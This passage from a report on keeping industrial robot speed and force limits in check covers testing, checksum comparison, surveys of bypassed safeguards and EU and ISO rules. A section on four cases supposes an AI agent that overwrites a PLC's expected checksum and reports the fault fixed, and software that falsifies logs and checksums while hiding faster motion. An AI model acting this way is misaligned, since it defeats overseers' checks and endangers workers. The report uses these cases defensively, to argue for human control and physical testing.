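A tester can also measure stopping time by opening the gate in automatic mode and using a separate instrument to time how long the arm takes to stand still. If it takes longer than it did at validation, somebody may have changed the stop reaction, but worn brakes or a heavier tool could also be the cause. On an ABB robot, up to 24 milliseconds can pass between a stop signal on an ordinary safety wire and the order to stop, and the arm then needs time to brake. For its own speed and position checks, FANUC calculates the stopping distance as speed multiplied by the interval between checks, plus the distance the arm travels while stopping. At the default interval of 8 milliseconds, the tool moves 2 mm at 250 mm/s, or 12 mm at 1,500 mm/s, before braking can begin. FANUC also warns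 that one type of stop can delay the cut in motor power by up to two seconds.

If the robot has a force limit, the tester can press the tool against a force-measuring device and read the force at which the arm stops. ABB says to turn off collision detection first, presumably because it could stop the arm before the safety controller does. On every model except the CRB 15000, the tool should press in the direction it is moving. Otherwise friction makes the check less sensitive and the arm may stop only above the configured force, so the tester could mistake a correct limit for a loosened one.

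Comparing the current configuration with a copy stored elsewhere takes less effort and shows exactly which setting changed. FANUC's reports are text files, so ordinary comparison software can find the differences. In the forum thread *Does rewriting the Safety of Safemove without applying any changes alter the*, an ABB user compared two backups to see what rewriting the same settings had changed. But the comparison is only partly independent, because the current values still come from the robot.

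### How often anyone checks

Robot makers require thorough tests when someone changes a safety setting, but very few after that. The only maintenance test that ABB lists for SafeMove is to trigger a safety stop and confirm that the motors lose power and cannot be switched back on. ABB says the safety controller tests its own internal functions. Both checks would pass if someone had changed the speed limit to 1,500 mm/s, because the hardware would still work correctly.

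On ABB robots, an integrator can configure a brake test at intervals of 2 to 720 hours. If nobody runs the test in time, the robot stops, unless the integrator has chosen a warning instead. The maintenance instructions include no similar deadline for testing a speed limit.

FANUC asks plants to test the emergency stop, or to switch the controller off and on, at least twice a year. Neither action tests the 250 mm/s limit. Restarting the controller could make a forgotten change take effect, so a restart is a good time to compare the signature number with the recorded one.

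It is unclear how often plants repeat the speed, force and border tests, because the makers' manuals give no figures. If a plant has no schedule of its own, a loosened limit could last until the next planned change to the cell.

### What surveys of bypassed safeguards show

The best evidence of how often people deliberately weaken machine protection concerns physical safeguards. DGUV, the umbrella organisation of Germany's statutory accident insurers, surveyed 839 people between 2020 and 2022, most of them workplace safety specialists. According to DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, respondents estimated on average that people had bypassed safeguards on 27.2% of machines, temporarily on 17.2% and permanently on 10%.

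Just over half of the respondents (50.7%) said that a superior had known about a bypass, and only 16.9% clearly said no. Respondents from companies that tolerated bypassing estimated that it affected 33% of machines, compared with 22.9% in other companies. They also reported accidents from bypassing about twice as often (36.8% against 17.9%). Companies that tolerate bypassing may be careless in other ways too, so tolerance alone may not explain the difference.

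These figures come from respondents' estimates, not from inspections. DGUV recruited respondents through trade fairs, journals and social media, so people interested in the subject may have been more likely to answer. The estimates also varied widely.

Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues had studied the problem earlier, in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (2006), because no reliable estimates existed. According to an announcement of their results on DGUV's website, about 1,000 experts indicated that bypassing affected at least 37% of stationary industrial machines. But DGUV's later report describes the earlier result as more than a third of safeguards on metalworking machines being bypassed. The apparent fall from 37% to 27.2% may therefore come from measuring different things.

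*GERMANY* (2022), a news item from EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, attributes about 10,000 injuries a year to bypassed safeguards and cites DGUV's newer survey. DGUV asked whether an accident had ever happened, not how many happened each year, so the annual figure must depend on other data.

None of the questions concerned robot settings, so the 27.2% figure does not show how many robots have loosened limits. Some of the motives for bypassing also apply to robot settings. Respondents most often linked bypassing to troubleshooting (63.3%), followed by setting up machines (52.1%) and repairing them (51.1%). A technician has a similar reason to change a speed limit that keeps stopping the arm. However, DGUV says that a lack of suitable modes encourages bypassing, and robots have manual modes for this kind of work. Changing a limit also requires a password or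 user right, which most operators should not have.

A loosened safety limit may last longer than a physical bypass because anyone walking past can see a missing fence panel, but not a changed setting. Restoring the setting also requires the right credentials and another restart, so a change that a technician intended for one shift could easily become permanent. Installation work carries a similar risk. In DGUV's survey, 21.3% of respondents had seen a manufacturer's staff bypass safeguards, most often during installation and commissioning.

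Even with these reservations, authorised staff are probably the most common cause of loosened robot limits, since the published attacks on robot safety functions come from researchers. If an alert goes only to the supervisor who asked for a faster cycle, the limit may stay at 1,500, so the alert should also go to someone who is not responsible for output.

### Four cases in the example cell

Assume that the cell has an ABB robot whose program commands 1,500 mm/s everywhere and relies on SafeMove Assistant in the worker's zone.

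Suppose a technician raises a robot's speed limit to save seven seconds per cycle. The change causes a restart, adds a log entry and alters the checksum, and the technician has little reason to hide any of this if the supervisor approves. The worker would see the tool moving faster in the first cycle, but would already be exposed to it. The limit could stay uncorrected for months if everyone who notices the change assumes it is official. A PLC that checks the overall checksum would prevent this by blocking the robot from starting.

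An outsider with a stolen engineering login can make the same change over the network at night. Any log entry that records the user would show the name of the technician who owns the login. That technician is most likely to recognise the entry as false, so the plant could send each account holder a daily list of changes made under their name. The PLC would also detect the change, unless the login lets the outsider edit the program that sends the checksum.

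The clues may reach different departments. IT staff may see a login at a strange hour while the safety engineer sees a new checksum, and neither is alarming by itself. *Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots* (Gleirscher, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) describes a framework in which safety and security specialists work separately but exchange information at agreed points. While the robot is in use, they also check that earlier safety claims still hold. In the example cell, a shared list of logins, restarts and checksums would be enough to connect the two clues.

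An AI agent with valid credentials leaves the same traces as a technician. If it has its own account, a reviewer can tell its changes from the staff's. The risk is greatest if the agent also maintains the checks. Suppose the PLC does not start the robot because the checksum has changed, and a manager tells the agent to get production running. If the agent can edit the PLC's program, it might replace the expected checksum with the new one and report that it has fixed the fault. A person should therefore control the expected checksum.

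Software that controls only the main controller may be unable to change the speed limit. If the limit is unchanged and the software commands 1,500 mm/s in the worker's zone, the safety controller visibly stops the arm. The danger is much greater if the software finds a flaw that lets it load a new safety configuration, because the pendant display, the log and the reported checksum could then all be false. The restart and the arm's motion would still be evidence, but the software could keep the tool at 240 mm/s for weeks before moving it faster.

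| Case | Traces | Likely finder | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technician saving cycle time | Restart, log entry, new checksum, faster motion | The worker; the safety engineer if the supervisor approves | One cycle to notice, perhaps months to correct |
| Outsider with a stolen login | Restart and login at an odd hour, log entry, new checksum, perhaps faster motion | The PLC; otherwise the owner of the login or a reviewer | None before the next automatic start if the PLC compares checksums; otherwise days to months |
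| AI agent with valid credentials | The same as for the technician, under the agent's account | The PLC, if the agent cannot edit its program; otherwise whoever reviews the agent's work | The same as for the outsider |
| Software on the main controller that cannot load a configuration | A safety stop when the arm exceeds 250 mm/s | The safety controller | Milliseconds |
| Software on the main controller that can load a configuration | Restart, perhaps faster motion; other traces may be false | Someone who tests the arm physically | Until the next test, or until an accident |

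The delay in the last row depends almost entirely on the plant's testing schedule. Testing the speed limit every Monday before the worker's shift would reduce the average delay to 3.5 days. If a plant tests only after planned changes, the delay has no upper limit.

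## What standards and law require

No robot maker's manual sets a date for retesting the 250 mm/s speed limit, and standards and law do not directly set one either. Most of the rules apply to the robot's maker and the cell's integrator, not the plant that runs the cell. They mainly protect the limit against accidental corruption, such as a memory fault, and against changes by people without credentials. Few of them cover people who misuse valid credentials.

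Standards are voluntary, but they have legal effect in Europe. Once the European Union lists a standard as *harmonised* with a law, a maker who follows the standard may presume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

### Setting safety values by software

ISO 13849-1 applies first, while the manufacturer is designing the safety controller and its configuration software. It defines performance levels and sets rules for entering safety values through software. The manufacturer must supply a dedicated tool that prevents unauthorised changes, for example with a password. The tool must check that each value is in a valid range and guard against corrupted or incomplete data. If the tool is not itself built to safety standards, the safety controller can send the received value back for a skilled person to confirm. Someone then verifies and documents each setting.

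FANUC's verify screen follows this pattern. If a technician typed 1,500 mm/s instead of 250, a range check alone would not catch the error, because 1,500 mm/s is a valid speed elsewhere in the example cell.

These rules deal thoroughly with accidents. Their protection against an unauthorised person depends on the strength of the password. They do not stop an authorised technician from choosing a dangerous value, because the same technician is allowed to both enter and confirm it.

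### The robot standard and its two editions

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot, which ISO's *Robotics* (2025) treats as an incomplete machine because it has no tool or task yet. Part 2 covers the finished application and the cell, so it applies to the integrator.

The 2011 edition already required makers to protect software limits against unauthorised change and to let a new limit take effect only after a restart. It also required a mode selector that people can lock in each position, such as a key switch, or another method that restricts access in the same way. It had no cybersecurity requirements.

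The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 adds requirements for cybersecurity "to the extent that it applies to industrial robot safety", according to the American standards body ANSI, which also lists new requirements for operating modes. The standard would therefore cover a stolen login that can raise the speed limit, but not a stolen production recipe. In KEBA's interview *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, Christian Leng singles out the way the new edition handles manual reduced speed as a welcome change.

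Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that the new edition requires more than 20 safety functions, while the 2011 edition required only a few. Each function with an adjustable limit adds a setting for the plant to protect.

WSPS's *New ISO 10218:2025*, a Canadian training session, lists cybersecurity threat assessments among the highlights of the revision. Universal Robots already makes the integrator responsible for such an assessment. The integrator has to identify the threats, divide the network into trusted zones, and specify what each component needs. The assessment could reveal an AI agent's account before anyone gives the agent the Safety password, but only if the integrator counts authorised users among the threats.

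BSI's *Robotics* (2025), the British publication of Part 1, replaces the 2011 edition, which BSI has withdrawn. Robots on sale may still have certificates for the 2011 edition. ABB revised its SafeMove manual in June 2025, but the list of changes does not include a move to the new edition. Since a manual's date doesn't reliably show which edition applies, a buyer should check the certificate for the exact controller and software version. The edition matters because a certificate for the 2011 edition is no evidence that anyone assessed the robot's cybersecurity.

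### Standards for security threats

IEC TS 63074 guides designers in finding the security threats and weaknesses that could stop a machine's safety function from working, and refers them to the IEC 62443 series for countermeasures. In the example cell, a designer would ask what happens to the 250 mm/s limit if somebody takes over the engineering PC.

IEC 62443 covers industrial control systems in general and has four *security levels*. Level 1 protects against casual or accidental misuse, and level 4 against skilled attackers with ample resources. Two of its requirements bear directly on safety settings:

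- From level 2, the system must identify each human user individually. A code shared by six technicians cannot do this.
- At level 4, the system must support *dual approval*, in which two people approve an action that could have serious consequences.

Dual approval is the clearest protection in any of these standards against a person who misuses valid credentials. If raising the 1,500 mm/s limit required a second person's approval, neither a careless technician nor an intruder with one stolen login could raise it alone. A plant can require dual approval for its safety settings without meeting the rest of level 4, provided the robot supports it. ABB's separate right to lock a configuration doesn't give the same protection, because the robot can run before anyone locks the configuration.

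### The Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, turns several of these ideas into legal duties. It replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006 and applies from 20 January 2027. The manufacturer must meet its requirements before selling a machine or putting it into service. The manufacturer of a robot cell is normally the integrator, but a plant that builds a cell for its own use also counts as the manufacturer.

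Under the heading "Protection against corruption", the manufacturer must identify safety-critical software and data and protect them against accidental or intentional corruption. Connecting another device, including a remote one, must not create a hazard. The machine must also collect evidence of any "legitimate or illegitimate intervention" in its software and of any change to its configuration. This includes approved changes, such as a technician's edit of a setting from 250 to 1,500.

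Under a separate requirement, control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties, and a log of interventions and of new versions of safety software must remain available for five years after each upload. PolyScope X keeps its audit log for 90 days, and FANUC's normal setting keeps three reports, so a maker may have to store more records or store them elsewhere. The five-year log serves only to demonstrate conformity when a national authority asks for it, so the regulation does not guarantee the plant a copy for its own investigation.

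Under the regulation's most far-reaching sentence, the manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings where this could create a hazard. The regulation defines "operator" to include people who install, adjust, maintain or repair the machine. On a literal reading, the manufacturer must build the example cell so that even an authorised technician cannot raise the limit to 1,500 mm/s in the worker's zone.

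That reading is hard to apply, because plants have to reconfigure robots for new products and a controller cannot determine whether a new value is dangerous without data on where people stand. An integrator could keep the credentials for the worker's zone and let the plant change only harmless settings. Under a narrower reading, a properly assessed and validated change would count as a new decision by whoever takes on the manufacturer's role. Which reading applies matters to a plant that expects its own staff to edit safety limits after January 2027.

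The regulation also covers mode selectors. People must be able to lock the selector in each position, but the manufacturer may replace it with another method that restricts certain functions to certain categories of operator. A password or personal login can meet this condition. A wired key switch requires the person changing the mode to stand at the cell, but the regulation does not expressly require this. The manufacturer must also make it possible for users to test safety functions, where applicable, and supply any special equipment and procedures they need. The regulation sets no interval for the speed test.

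### Amendments and the missing standard

The date of 20 January 2027 still stands after two attempts to change the rules around it. CECIMO's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026) makes the case for a delay on behalf of the machine tool industry and its allies. According to *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, published by IBF Solutions, which sells compliance software, the groups wanted the cybersecurity requirements to wait until 11 December 2027, when the Cyber Resilience Act applies in full. They argued that the supporting standards would come too late, that official guidance was missing, and that compliance would, by the industry's own estimate, cost more than one million euros for each platform architecture.

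The European Trade Union Confederation objected, arguing that manufacturers have known about hazards from remote access since the 2006 directive and that companies unwilling to prepare would not use the extra time.

An EU regulation of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed how the law treats AI in machines. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reproduces the changes, and none of them moves the Machinery Regulation's starting date. A Northern Ireland Assembly paper on the same amendment also gives that date as 20 January 2027.

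EN 50742 is meant to show manufacturers how to meet the requirements on protection against corruption. The December 2025 draft, *Safety of machinery* (2025) from CENELEC, the European body for electrical standards, offers one route for machine builders and another for companies that already use IEC 62443. CENELEC closed the public consultation in February 2026. According to IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption*, the final draft was out for a vote on 5 October 2026, little more than three months before the regulation applies.

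In the machine builders' method, the designer first lists what needs protection, then judges how exposed it is, how capable an attacker would be and how much time they would have. The result is a level from 0, for fully isolated networks, to 3, where an attack is highly probable. In the example cell, the same 250 mm/s limit could need a higher level after the plant connects the robot to a remote maintenance service.

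IBF Solutions describes secure access to safety-relevant values, checks on who sent a command, and a safe stop if the safety control finds corrupted data. Manufacturers must explain how to read the log, and where digital records are impracticable, physical evidence such as a broken seal can replace them. These measures would hinder intruders and help reviewers. However, the 2025 draft states that it does not address the role of the user, so it does not cover how a plant hands out passwords, including whether an AI agent gets one.

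### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) covers products with software or network connections, from baby monitors to robot controllers. Since 11 September 2026, as the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) announced, makers have had to report certain security problems. Mondaq's *Cyber Resilience Act* sets out the deadlines, which start when the maker becomes aware that attackers are exploiting a flaw or that a severe incident has compromised the product's security:

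| Report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours |
| Final report on an exploited flaw | Within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available |
| Final report on a severe incident | Within one month of the incident notification |

If someone used the 2026 Dashboard Server flaw against a factory today, the EU Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) would require Universal Robots to send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the attack. The same duty would not apply if a technician only raised the speed limit with a valid password, because that doesn't exploit a flaw. The CRA doesn't require the plant to report the change either.

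The remaining duties apply from 11 December 2027. Makers must then handle flaws throughout a *support period* based on how long people are likely to use the product. This period must be at least five years unless the expected use is shorter. Makers must still report exploited flaws after support ends, so users of an old robot might get a warning but no patch.

The CRA also requires makers to protect programs and configurations against changes "not authorised by the user". This covers malware that rewrites the 250 mm/s limit, but an owner who lets an agent load safety configurations has authorised its account. The harmonised standards that would help makers assess their own products are not yet available, according to Mondaq's *Countdown To Compliance*.

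### Practice in the United States

The United States has no federal regulation specifically for industrial robots. The workplace safety agency, OSHA, relies on general rules about guarding machines and isolating their power, and on employers' general duty to protect workers from recognised serious hazards. American industry uses ISO 10218 under the name ANSI R15.06. *A3 Announces Revises Standard for Industrial Robot Safety* reported in 2025 that a new American version based on the revised ISO standard was due that year. An integrator's contract can make the standard binding, so a plant should check which edition its contract names.

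### Whether compliance would stop an AI system

Suppose the maker and integrator of the example cell follow every rule, and the owner then gives an AI agent an account that can load safety configurations. The table shows how much of this situation each rule covers.

| Rule | Accidental corruption | Unauthorised change | Misuse by an authorised user |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13849-1 | Covered in detail | Covered, for example by a password | Not prevented |
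| ISO 10218, 2025 edition | Covered through its functional safety requirements | Covered where it affects safety | Depends on the threat assessment |
| IEC TS 63074 | Not its main subject | Covered | Depends on the threats considered |
| IEC 62443 | Partly covered | Covered, by security level | Personal accounts from level 2; dual approval at level 4 |
| Machinery Regulation | Covered | Covered | Change recorded; hazardous changes barred, but the practical reach is unclear |
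| EN 50742, draft | Covered | Covered | Interventions logged; the user's role not addressed |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Covered | Covered | Not covered if the owner authorised the change |

Most of these rules would let the agent raise the limit to 1,500 mm/s, because they allow anyone with the credentials to make the change. The log would show the agent's account and the new value, which would help an investigator but wouldn't protect a worker who entered the zone before anyone checked the log.

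The Machinery Regulation comes closest to forbidding the change, though it was not written with such an agent in mind. Its definition of an operator covers only people. If the integrator built the agent into the cell, the ban on hazardous changes "generated by the machinery" could apply. If the plant later connected the agent from a PC, the rule on connected devices would be more relevant. Both rules place the duty on the manufacturer, who may not know what rights the owner will give the agent.

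Additional rules apply to machines with "self-evolving" behaviour. These machines must not act beyond their defined task and movement space. Manufacturers must also make it possible to record the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems, with the records kept for one year. An agent that learns on the job could fall under these rules, but it is less clear that one with a fixed AI model would. Raising a machine's speed limit would not, in itself, take it outside its defined movement space.

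The 2026 amendment will bring further requirements into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI systems that are safety components or are themselves products under the regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) gives the example of a vision system that detects people. An AI agent that directs the robot arm while a separate safety controller protects the worker may not be covered, even if the agent has the password to that controller.

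Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* criticises the delay for leaving AI safety components without equivalent AI-specific rules in the meantime. EUROGIP points out that the regulation's general safety requirements still apply. Both are right, but the agent still has permission to load a configuration. The owner has to remove that permission or require a person to approve each change.

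Compliance would help much more against an AI system that lacks safety credentials than against one that has them. Protecting robots against intentional corruption should rule out weaknesses such as the UR3's acceptance of homemade updates, and individual logins would make stolen access easier to trace.

### Robots already installed

Most robots in use in 2027 will predate the new rules. The Machinery Regulation does not require owners to rebuild machines that were lawfully on the market under the old directive, and the draft of EN 50742 excludes machinery installed before its publication. The owner of an ABB cell from 2022 can therefore keep its existing log and login system.

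A finished robot cell that an integrator first puts into service in March 2027 is a new machine and must meet the regulation, even if the integrator bought the arm in 2026. The integrator should obtain the necessary security information from the robot's maker before buying the arm.

A later change can also bring an old cell under the new rules if it is a *substantial modification*, meaning a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not plan and that creates a hazard or increases a risk. The change must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve modifying the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machinery.

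Raising the speed limit from 250 to 1,500 mm/s increases the risk, but it may not meet the whole definition if the right remedy is to restore the original limit. Connecting an AI agent to an old cell could meet it if the agent's less predictable movements made a new laser scanner necessary and the integrator had to alter the safety control system to connect the scanner. Because the definition depends on what the change requires, a plant cannot avoid the duties by leaving out a scanner that the cell needs.

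The main requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) apply to products placed on the market from 11 December 2027, and to older products that are substantially modified after that date. The reporting duties already cover older products. If attackers exploit a flaw in a robot sold in 2019, its maker has to report the flaw but doesn't have to supply a fix.

The plant's more immediate obligation comes from the EU directive on work equipment, which applies to both old and new machines. Employers must keep equipment safe throughout its working life. Where deterioration could endanger workers, they must also have competent people inspect it periodically and after events such as modifications. An employer who relies on the 250 mm/s limit to protect a worker would find it hard to justify never checking that the limit still works, although the directive does not mention checksums or require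 a weekly speed test.
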